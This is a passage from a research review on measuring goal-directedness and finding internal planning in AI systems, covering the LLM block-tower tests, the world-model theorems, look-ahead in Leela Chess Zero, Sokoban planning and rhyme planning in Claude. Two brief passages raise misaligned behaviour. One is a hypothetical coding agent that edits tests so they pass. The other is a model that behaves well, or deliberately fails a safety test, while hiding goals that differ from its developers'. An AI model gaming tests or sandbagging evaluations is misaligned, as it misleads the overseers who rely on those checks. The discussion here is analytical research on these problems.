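Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue more generally that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their examples involve mice in unusual situations. If there is no cheese anywhere, wandering at random is as good a way of getting it as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every policy is equally good at reaching the black hole.

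MacDermott and colleagues give a system a goal-directedness score of zero for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then the highest possible score, so when there is no cheese, all mice count as equally goal-directed towards it. This seems harmless to me, because a mouse's behaviour in that case provides no evidence about whether it wants cheese, so zero is the right score.

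Their objection about how precisely to state a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can test some of these possibilities, for example by swapping the cheese for bread, but there will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested. This matters in practice. In the grid with the cliff, the actual goal of the policy with four goal squares scored 18.9 and a narrower one scored 35.4, so choosing the goal with the highest score would have given the wrong answer about what the policy was made to do.

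Other agents make the calculation harder still. Suppose two mice are competing for the same cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bad at following a smell, or it may be bluffing. To decide which, the first mouse has to consider how the second one reasons, which may include reasoning about the first. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the known methods for such problems quickly need too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

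I think these arguments show that whether a system counts as an optimiser depends on our choices, but not that the answer is arbitrary. Once we have chosen the candidate goals, the variables and the alternative explanations, the score depends only on the system. Almost any sensible choices will also make a goal more useful for explaining Stockfish's behaviour than the rolling ball's. The choices matter much more for the thermostat, which Dennett regarded as a borderline case.

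### Testing language models

A language model may fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't make full use of the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

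goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

A model that fully uses its capabilities scores 1, even if the result is poor. For example, if random choices produce towers with an average height of 15 cm, and a model could achieve 17 cm by fully using its capabilities but achieves 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. The formula doesn't apply to a stone, because full use of a stone's capabilities achieves no more than chance, which makes the denominator zero.

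The experiments took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues tested how well the model could measure by separately asking it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how tall its towers would have been if it had measured equally well in the tower task. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and added irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

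Most of the eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tested in March and April 2025 were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and then built a worse tower than it could have. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower to instructions, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it.

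The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it stayed well below what it could have achieved.

The score is based on the assumption that the model's goal is the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may also have trained the models to keep their output short and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing those aims very effectively. The score doesn't distinguish a model that only weakly pursues its goal from one that is balancing it against another goal.

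The choice of goal can matter even more for coding agents. Suppose an agent has to repair 100 programs, each with its own tests. It repairs 60 of them, and edits the tests for the other 40 so that they pass. If we assume its goal is to make tests pass, it succeeds all 100 times, and editing the tests looks like a skilful way to pursue that goal. If we assume its goal is to produce working programs, it succeeds 60 times and fails the other 40.

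*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's moves with the best possible ones. The researchers described grids with walls to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as text and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model chose optimal moves less often when the grids were larger and had more walls. But its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. We would expect this if the goal explains the moves and the layout's irrelevant features don't.

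Adding a key to the grid complicated the explanation. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked the route. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Another grid had two equally good routes, one of which passed the key, and the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. If we treat this as a single choice between two routes, the measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives about 0.09 bits of goal-directedness towards the key.

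The model may have learned from its training text that keys in games are usually worth collecting. That habit would produce the same moves as a weak desire for keys, so it would be misleading to conclude that the model has such a desire. The case resembles Barnett's imagined network, which goes on collecting keys after it has enough, except that here we don't know the rule behind the behaviour. To separate a habit from a goal, the researchers could vary what the key does, as Kenton and colleagues' test requires. For example, they could tell the model that picking up the key ends the game and see whether it starts to avoid the key.

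Arghal and colleagues stress that even a good behavioural test has limits. Repeated failure may show only that a task is too hard. A model whose goals differ from its developers' could also behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever that served its own goals. Its behaviour throughout the test would then fit both the hypothesis that it has the intended goals and the hypothesis that it has other goals and is waiting to pursue them, so no score based on that behaviour could distinguish the two.

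## What theorems and experiments show about the inside of policies

To tell apart goals that would produce the same behaviour, we have to learn something about what happens inside a system. Some researchers try to prove that certain behaviour requires a certain internal structure, while others examine the internals of trained networks.

### The agent structure problem

In 2024, Altair led a small team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, that tried to work out what such a proof would have to show. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, he asks under what conditions agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. He defines agent-like structure as having three parts. A world model starts with no information about which world it is in and improves as observations arrive. A planning module generates candidate actions and uses the world model to predict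 their outcomes. A representation of values then determines which outcome to prefer. Altair calls the systems he studies policies, but he means mechanisms with an internal state, not just the rules they compute.

He imagines running every possible mechanism in every environment of some large class and discarding the mechanisms that perform badly, then asks what the survivors have in common. The environments have to vary because, if they were all mazes without loops, a mechanism that always followed the left-hand wall would survive without having anything like a plan.

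Lookup tables are a worse problem. Any successful mechanism can be replaced by a table that lists its action after each possible sequence of observations. The table performs equally well, so no performance test can exclude it, yet Altair thinks it has no agent structure. He therefore adds a limit on the length of a mechanism's description. With two possible observations at each step, a complete table for T steps needs 2 + 4 + … + 2^T rows, or 2^(T+1) − 2. If each row stores one bit, a limit of a million bits rules out complete tables for more than 18 steps. A program that computes its actions can run for any number of steps without getting longer.

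If the length limit is too tight, no mechanism qualifies, because very short programs can do little. Altair therefore sets the limit to at least the description length of some mechanism with full agent structure. He would then like to find a function that takes a mechanism's length, running time and shortfall from ideal performance, and returns the least agent structure it could have. With such a function, we could use a trained network's parameter count and results to work out how agent-like it must be. Altair doesn't yet call this a conjecture, because nobody has defined an amount of agent structure. He also allows that some mechanisms might perform perfectly without agent structure, and would find a proof of that just as exciting.

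The counter game shows that a limit on length isn't enough to guarantee search. The program that uses remainders plays perfectly and is shorter than the searching program, so tightening the limit rules out the searching program first. A varied class of environments might reverse this, because if it contained thousands of games, each with its own trick, a list of the tricks could take more space than one general search that works from the rules. How likely the conjecture is to hold therefore depends on how many short cuts the environments allow.

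### Recovering a world model from a policy

Altair lists some weaker theorems that might be easier to prove. One is that policies that perform well end up containing a model of their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Their result is relevant to an old dispute with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one.

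The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, there are at least two actions, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

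For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. An agent with δ = 0 is perfect, and one with δ = 0.5 may succeed half as often as a perfect one. In this theorem, a world model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

We can recover such a model by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, but we don't know this number. We tell the agent to press the button ten times, and let it choose whether to aim for the door opening at most r times or more than r times. If the two options begin with different actions, the agent's first action shows which one it has chosen.

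| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

With ten presses, a perfect agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when we raise r to 7. This happens only if the door's probability is between about 0.645 and 0.742. With a hundred presses, the agent switches at 70, which narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. An agent that may succeed only half as often as a perfect one could switch at 6, 7 or 8 with ten presses, so its switch still narrows the range, but by less.

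Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. For P = 0.7, the formula gives these limits:

| Depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.20 |
| 10,001 | 0.0065 | 0.0092 | 0.020 |

Even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent must therefore encode accurate probabilities if it maintains that rate on very deep goals. It can still be ignorant of rare events. If an event has probability 0.001, a perfect agent at depth 101 may be off by 0.0045, several times the true probability, so it may be impossible to tell from its policy whether the event ever happens.

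The result doesn't hold for short-sighted agents, whose goals must all come true immediately after their first action. Suppose one button opens the door 70 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. An agent that gets only one press should choose the first button, but it should make the same choice if the figures are 2 per cent and 1 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't work out useful limits on any of the probabilities from the policy of an optimal short-sighted agent.

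They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. This result matters because hardly any real system is competent at every goal in a large class.

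The proof covers only fully observable environments. Judging by its title, a later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to partially observable ones.

### Why a world model is not yet a search

An enormous table that lists the best action for every history and every goal up to depth 101 meets all the conditions of the theorem, so we can query it about the door and recover the probability of 0.7. But no entry in the table contains that number or predicts that the door will open. "Contains", in the paper's title, means that the policy determines the model, not that some part of the mechanism represents it. The theorem has no equivalent of Altair's limit on length, which would exclude the table.

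Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also prove nothing about the agent's own values, because somebody else supplies the goal each time. Their theorem therefore guarantees at most one of the three parts of Altair's agent structure, and only as information that an outsider could extract.

Richens and colleagues' result is still stronger than its predecessors, because it shows that a policy which passes their tests of competence has to reflect how its environment works. According to them, the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 shows only that a regulator which minimises the entropy of its environment must follow a deterministic policy, and not, as it is supposed to show, that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. The deterministic policy could be to do the same thing in every state.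 Theorems in decision theory that derive beliefs and a utility function from choices may assign beliefs even to a policy that acts at random, and those beliefs needn't have anything to do with the real environment.

The method can also miss knowledge. If a system's internal state encodes that the door opens 70 per cent of the time, but the system plans so badly that it fails most deep goals, its actions may not reveal that probability. We might then find it only by examining the internal state.

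### Whether training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues argued that search is a compact way to store a complicated policy, so training that favours compact programs may produce search. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Vendrov objects that a short program can take a very large amount of computation to run. For example, one of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which takes more than 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items.

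People often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts the parameters of a fixed-size network, which has perhaps 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of working memory, to find the best approximate answers within those limits. If there are 30 legal moves at every turn in a chess game, a position has 27,000 continuations three turns deep. A network that could make only a thousand rough evaluations couldn't search them all, but it could use the same capacity for one much more careful judgement of the current position. Vendrov concludes that training on realistic tasks is much less likely to produce search than people commonly believe.

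He says the claim doesn't rule out controllers that represent a target and steer towards it, as a thermostat does. He adds that search may still work better where there are few regularities to learn, as in mazes with random layouts. He also says the comparison with evolution may mislead, because evolved designs have to be encoded in a small genome, so evolution favours short descriptions more strongly than gradient descent does.

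Wentworth replied in the comments that listing actions and evaluating each is only the crudest kind of search. He uses the word for any method that finds good solutions to a broad class of problems. People do this mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies, and rarely evaluate complete solutions. Vendrov answered that this definition would also cover the standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations, which calculates the answer without considering any wrong ones. He preferred to treat search as a matter of degree, with human problem-solving towards the lower end.

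Vendrov's argument seems strong against a network that enumerates thousands of options in one pass. It is weaker against one that uses learned judgement to pick two or three promising lines and looks only at those, since this takes little computation. A commenter expected networks to end up combining judgement and search in this way, and Vendrov agreed that they might already be learning something like it.

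*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) discusses how the design of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, affects their ability to search. A transformer passes its input through a fixed series of layers, each with its own parameters, and no layer can send information back to itself. This limits how many sequential steps it can take before each output. It also weakens the argument from compactness. A search program can store one routine for evaluating positions and call it repeatedly, but a transformer that needs the routine at five successive stages has to learn it five times. A language model partly escapes this restriction when it writes out its reasoning, because every word it writes becomes input for the next pass.

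However, they suggest that training may favour separate, reusable parts, because changing one part is then less likely to break the others. A system that solves problems by dividing them into subproblems also needs a search that can accept different targets, even if its final objective is always the same.

### What would count as finding a search

NicholasKees and janus point out that an experimenter who looks only for a list of candidate moves could miss a network's search, because the network might search through threats or other constraints and never represent such a list. A chess player, for example, may think about threats instead of moves, because every good plan has to deal with a serious threat. Similarly, someone planning a long journey can decide to go to the airport before choosing an exact destination.

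Researchers can also conclude that a network performs search when it doesn't. They often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity. Probes can predict "king safety" from the activity of the chess program AlphaZero, but they might be responding to the number of pieces on the board, which is related to king safety. Even if the information is there, the network may not use it, so in the better experiments researchers also change the internal activity and check whether the output changes as expected.

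Difficulties like these led Rubi Hudson to warn, in *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), that the project may be too conceptually fraught to be worth pursuing. But even without an agreed definition of search, experiments can show whether a network represents a future event and uses that representation, whether it compares several options, and whether it picks among them according to an objective it represents. When its task is to choose a plan, a network clearly meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition only if it does all three.

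### Gradient descent inside a network

Some of the earliest evidence concerns networks that don't plan at all. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues published work on transformers that learn from examples in their input by gradient descent. The earlier regression problem, which asks what goes with 4 given the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4.1) and (3, 5.9), shows how this is possible. Gradient descent can start with a slope of 0 and repeatedly add

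0.05 × (27.9 − 14 × slope)

where 27.9 is the sum of each x times its y, and 14 is the sum of the squared x values. The slope becomes 1.395, then 1.814, then 1.939, and approaches the best value of 1.993.

After the first step, the prediction for 4 is 4 × 1.395 = 5.58. We get the same number by multiplying each example's y by its x and by 4, adding up the results and multiplying the total by 0.05. This is a weighted sum of the examples' answers, with weights that depend on how each example's input relates to the question. A simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input, computes this kind of sum. Several such layers could therefore carry out several steps.

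We can't tell from the final answer whether a network works this way, because a single step with 1/14 in place of 0.05 gives the best slope, and so does the usual formula. But if the network takes small steps, we should find predictions of about 5.58, 7.25 and 7.76 in successive layers. Such a network would have an objective, but it would neither represent a future nor compare a set of plans. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) note in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that such studies use networks trained for research, on simple tasks that one simple algorithm can solve. They wanted to know what happens in a network trained for a harder purpose.

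### Look-ahead in a chess network

In the same year, Ruoss and colleagues reported a transformer that played chess at close to grandmaster level without any external search. This shows how much a single pass through a network can achieve, but not whether the network does it by recognising patterns on the current board or by looking ahead internally.

Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Leela normally combines it with a tree search, but they used the network alone. It was trained to match the choices of an earlier version that did search. Vendrov had been unsure whether such a network searches. He expected that AlphaZero's policy network didn't, but he hesitated because it was trained to imitate a search.

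Leela's network represents each of the 64 squares separately, so the researchers could examine what information it stores on each one. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, the information stored on h4 should influence its decision to move the knight.

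To test this, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards and copied its internal activity for one square, at one layer, from the altered board into the run on the original. When they did this for the square where the third move lands, the odds of the correct first move fell sharply. At layer 10, the average effect was equivalent to the probability falling from 50 to 13 per cent. Copying the activity of other squares mostly had much smaller effects, except for the square they had altered and the one where the first move lands.

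They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of its numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. They then trained a probe to find the third move's square from Leela's internal activity. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a copy of the network with random parameters.

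This is good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. It isn't evidence that Leela compares different lines, because Jenner and colleagues looked only at the best line in each puzzle. They also chose positions in which look-ahead was especially likely to help, so we can't infer from the results how often Leela uses it in ordinary play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network and found traces of later moves, the fifth and even the seventh, though his probes detected the seventh only weakly. How much a future move mattered depended heavily on the type of position, such as whether several moves landed on the same square. He also used 609 puzzles to study alternative lines of play. When he disrupted the squares that mattered for one line, the network often chose the other. This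 suggests that Leela keeps more than one option available and that the strength of each affects its choice, but it doesn't reveal an objective by which Leela scores them.

### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

Later work on Leela shows that finding look-ahead in a network isn't enough to predict what it will do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out, at each layer, the move Leela would have chosen if its calculation had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the final one. Their selection criteria yielded 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

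Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on the forgotten puzzles to check whether look-ahead had failed in these positions and the right move had come up by luck. The results were similar, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The network still represented the later moves of the winning line, and these representations still influenced the probability of the correct first move.

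The later layers seem to favour safe moves. In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent Leela played a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal activity to counteract this bias, it solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The bias, rather than a fault in the look-ahead, therefore probably caused most of the mistakes.

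The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move Leela chose. If Leela only searched for the move with the best predicted result, it should have played the correct one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers obtained the estimates by showing the network each new position separately, while Leela had to choose its move in a single pass. But it supports the earlier distinction between containing an optimiser and being one. Leela's policy combines look-ahead with habits that are sensible in most games, and the habits sometimes override the look-ahead.

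### Planning in Sokoban

The strongest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a simpler game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward, without a built-in world model or planning algorithm. Unlike Leela, this network runs its layers three times before each action and keeps an internal state between actions, so it has more opportunity to revise a plan.

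The researchers count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another to predict the direction in which a box would next leave it. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

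The researchers could also watch these routes develop. The network extended them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, working on several at once. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the plans they decoded became more accurate, as we would expect if the network was using the extra time to search. During training, extra time began to help the network solve more puzzles only once the network represented the arrows reasonably well.

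To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They then changed the network's internal activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and also marked the first step of the long route. As a control, they made changes of a similar size using random probes. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route.

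| Layer changed | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So the network represents future actions and acts on those representations. The evidence that it compares plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network first represents an obvious but impossible route, then replaces it with a longer one that works. In other examples, it reassigns a box to a different target. These look like evaluation, but they are individual cases that the researchers interpreted by eye.

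They also have not located the objective. Their intervention changed the plan directly, not the criterion the network uses to evaluate plans. It would be more revealing to find whatever makes the network choose one route over another and change it so that, for instance, the network plans to push the boxes into the corners. If the network then found good routes to the corners in levels it had never seen, it would be hard to deny that it searches for plans that meet an objective represented inside it.

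### Planning ahead in a language model

Language models also produce their output one piece at a time, so they can benefit from preparing for what comes later. Jenner and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which Pal and others could partly predict a model's future words from its earlier internal activity. That study didn't focus on whether this information influenced what the model wrote next.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a causal test on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the model already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to that word.

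The model therefore represented a future word and wrote towards it. It also had at least two candidate words available, but this doesn't show that it compared them. The model might have written "rabbit" because it judged how well each line would turn out, or only because the first line mentions a carrot, which made "rabbit" more active. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to find a judgement about the finished line in the model and show that changing that judgement changes the word.

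## Whether policies, cognitive processes and agents form one continuum

The networks in these experiments are hard to sort into those that search and those that don't. Leela's network looks a few moves ahead, but its later layers sometimes override the result with a safer move. If real systems mix methods like this, it may be better to ask how much a system optimises than whether it does. Answering that would require a scale that covers policies, chains of reasoning and whole agents.

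### From a ball in a valley to a robot

*The ground of optimization* offers such a scale, based on robustness. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom even if somebody pushes it on the way, but a barrier on the slope stops it. Flint then adds a robot that tries to get the ball to the bottom. The target set is still the bottom of the valley and the ball can still start anywhere on the slopes, but the robot can lift it over the barrier. A cleverer robot could deal with more kinds of obstacle. Flint sees a sequence of systems from the ball alone to an intelligent robot, with no point at which optimisation begins.

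Living things seem to fit this picture. One researcher asked whether a bacterium is an optimiser. It bobs about while inching towards sugar, growing and dividing, much as a bubble in boiling water does while inching upwards. Another researcher answered that the bacterium tries different directions and evaluates how much sugar it finds, while the bubble evaluates nothing. He still put both on one spectrum of control procedures, where more sophisticated ones reach their goals more efficiently or from a wider range of starting conditions.

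We can also construct a continuum of mechanisms. Consider a program for the counter game that stores the best move for every pile up to some size, and whether that move wins. It searches only until it reaches a stored pile. If it checks every line of play from twelve counters, the number of positions it examines depends on how much it has stored:

| Stored piles | Positions examined |
|---|---|
| None | 2,031 |
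| 1 to 4 | 289 |
| 1 to 8 | 25 |
| 1 to 12 | 1 |

The first program is a pure search and the last is a lookup table, but all four make the same moves. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the program stops being an optimiser when it no longer compares moves, which happens when the twelfth pile is stored. That line is clear, but adding the twelfth entry changes the program no more than adding any other. People who study trained networks have asked whether a growing collection of heuristics suddenly turns into an optimiser or gradually becomes more like one. The counter game shows that a gradual change is at least possible.

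A system can also combine direct and amortised optimisation. Beren Millidge, in his post for Conjecture, notes that programs such as AlphaGo use their learned mappings in fixed places, whereas people shift between habit and planning as the task demands. Somebody driving home may rely entirely on habit until a road is closed, and then start comparing routes. A person's position between the two extremes therefore changes with the situation.

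These examples are good evidence against a sharp line, but they don't give us a single scale. The four programs differ in how much they search, while Flint's systems differ in how much disturbance they withstand. Even robustness is hard to reduce to one number. Flint points out that the robot brings weaknesses that the ball alone doesn't have. If somebody cuts the robot's wires, the ball may still roll down by itself, but if somebody flips a sign in the robot's code, it may carry the ball to the highest point.

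Suppose the ball alone recovers from everything except barriers. With the robot, it gets past every barrier, but one in ten random changes to the robot's memory reverses the goal. Memory changes don't affect a ball without a robot, so if we test both systems with a mixture of barriers and memory changes, the robot makes the system more robust only if barriers make up more than one in eleven disturbances. We therefore have to decide which disturbances matter before we can say which system is more robust.

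### What learning adds

In the review published with *The ground of optimization*, Kosoy defines agency as optimisation plus learning. An agent can steer any world in a certain class towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Kosoy says that if we ignore learning and study the risks of optimisation in general, we have to include pandemics, since bacteria optimise for infection, and runaway global warming, which optimises for higher temperatures. Those dangers need very different solutions from the dangers of AI.

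Suppose a room contains ten unlabelled devices, each of which either warms or cools the room when it is on. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible rooms. A thermostat with a fixed rule about which devices to switch on in cold weather uses all ten correctly in only one of these rooms. A controller that tries each device once and reads the thermometer can identify its room in ten tests, and then use every device correctly in any of the 1,024. A stronger heater would help the fixed thermostat withstand colder weather, but wouldn't help it detect that a device has the opposite effect from the one its rule assumes. Making a system more robust therefore doesn't, by itself, give it the separate ability to learn.

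Success in many worlds doesn't always require learning. The perfect policy for the counter game wins from its nine winning piles against every possible opponent without learning anything about the opponent. Learning matters when different worlds require different actions. Even then it can fail, for example if testing one of the ten devices sets fire to the house. Kosoy mentions such traps but sets them aside.

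Flint places optimising systems between AI services in general, such as the face-recognition network, and goal-directed agents. He gives a tree as an example of an optimising system that isn't an agent. Kosoy objects that a tree isn't an AI and asks for an AI that optimises without being an agent. The stored digits for the counter game, together with the game itself, could be a very modest example, because they steer without learning. But Kosoy is concerned with systems powerful enough to be dangerous, and expects agency to be hard to avoid in those even if nobody designs it in.

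It can be hard to say whether a trained network is learning. In multi-armed bandit experiments, networks whose weights were frozen after training still explored the slot machines in each new problem and then kept to the best one. Some people concluded that a learning algorithm had emerged by itself. A critic replied that any good policy depends on what it observes, just as a program playing Pong has to respond to the ball's position. The two descriptions are compatible, because a policy is a fixed rule that maps whole histories to actions, and following such a rule can include finding out which machine pays best.

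The same may be true inside a single pass through a network. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues hypothesise that transformers perform strongly because their design is biased towards learned optimisation within the pass. If they are right, a network can adapt to new examples without changing its weights, so frozen weights don't show that a system has stopped learning.

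A researcher who doubted that bacteria are optimisers suggested a behavioural test, which an organism passes if a change in reward can make it adopt a new strategy and keep it even when the reward signal is absent. We could apply a similar test to Claude Code by letting a command delete some of its files once. It may avoid the command for the rest of the session but use it again the next day, unless it kept notes. Whether it has learned therefore depends on whether we are testing one session or a series of sessions that share notes.

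Learning also comes in degrees, because systems differ in how many kinds of world they can adapt to and how much evidence they need. Kosoy's argument therefore doesn't require a sharp boundary around agents, but it adds learning as a dimension that Flint's gradient lacks.

### Whether selection and control differ in type

Demski has a different reason for doubting a single scale. In *Selection vs Control*, he writes that selection and control seem to him to differ in type, somewhat as a map differs from the territory. A later reviewer of the post tried to make this more precise by describing selection as choosing the values of variables in a model, where those variables may not correspond to anything real. A control process, in contrast, acts directly on its environment. A thermostat, for example, can regulate the temperature a few minutes from now without modelling it.

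A selector takes a set of candidates and a way to score them, and returns one of the candidates. A controller takes a stream of observations and returns a stream of actions. A thermostat is a controller, and making it more accurate wouldn't give it candidates to compare.

But Demski also describes how selection can gradually become control as candidates become harder to evaluate. Suppose there are 64 candidates and two of them are good. If evaluation takes no effort, a program can check all 64. If it can check only 32, chosen at random, it finds a good candidate 75 per cent of the time, and with eight checks it finds one 24 per cent of the time. If it can't check any, it has to commit to one candidate, and will be right 3 per cent of the time unless it has some clue about where to look. At that point the clues play the same role as a controller's sensors.

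Another reviewer, who had studied control systems and numerical optimisation, doubted that the distinction helps much in predicting how a system will behave. A robot built around one mental strategy can emulate a robot built around another, and both brains and trained networks seem to consist of simple parts that can approximate a very wide range of functions. The reviewer found the distinction more useful for thinking of new possibilities than for ruling any out. This seems right about what a system could do in principle, but in practice a network that has to emulate a search in a few dozen steps can't examine many options.

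Ngo's comparison of evolution and people creates a further problem for a single scale. If we try to wipe out a virus and it keeps mutating, evolution steers the world back towards states where the virus still exists. Over a much longer period, evolution looks like a search that produces well-adapted organisms. Ngo concluded that evolution searches by repeated control, while humans control the world by repeatedly searching for a good next action and taking it.

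So neither search nor control is simply a more advanced form of the other, because each can be a component of the other. Ngo also pointed out that they have different interfaces. A search needs only a way to represent its final output, which may be as complex as an organism. To describe something as a controller, we have to identify its observations and actions, though each action is usually simple. He was inclined to call evolution an optimiser but not an agent, partly because it is too spread out to have a clear boundary. Another participant in the discussion used to define an agent as something that is both a searcher and a controller, but thought this might be too restrictive.

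### Whether every search is an optimising system

Even if control and search can each contain the other, everything that searches might also steer, which would make searching systems a subset of optimising systems. Adam Shimi proposed this in the comments on *Selection vs Control*, and Wentworth objected that a search within a false model of the world may not steer anything outside itself.

The searching program for the counter game can illustrate the objection. Suppose it counts the pile with a camera, and one counter has rolled out of view. The program always counts one too few and never takes more than it counts, so it always leaves at least one. Since the winner is whoever takes the last counter, the program can't win, however badly its opponent plays, while a player who chose moves at random would sometimes win. But the program's search works perfectly. When there are seven counters,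 it counts six, compares the three legal moves, and finds the only one that would win from six.

As Shimi and Wentworth agreed, the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we draw it around the computer, Shimi's claim holds for searches that converge, but then it means little more than that such searches tend to find an answer. The claim is false if the boundary includes the game. The problem can also arise without a broken camera. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent inside the world has to rely on models that fit within that world. Such models generally have to leave something out, and a search may exploit what is missing.

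The thermostat is the opposite case, since it steers the room's temperature without comparing any options. The program with the faulty camera searches better but the thermostat steers better, so no single ranking of the two systems can agree with both criteria.

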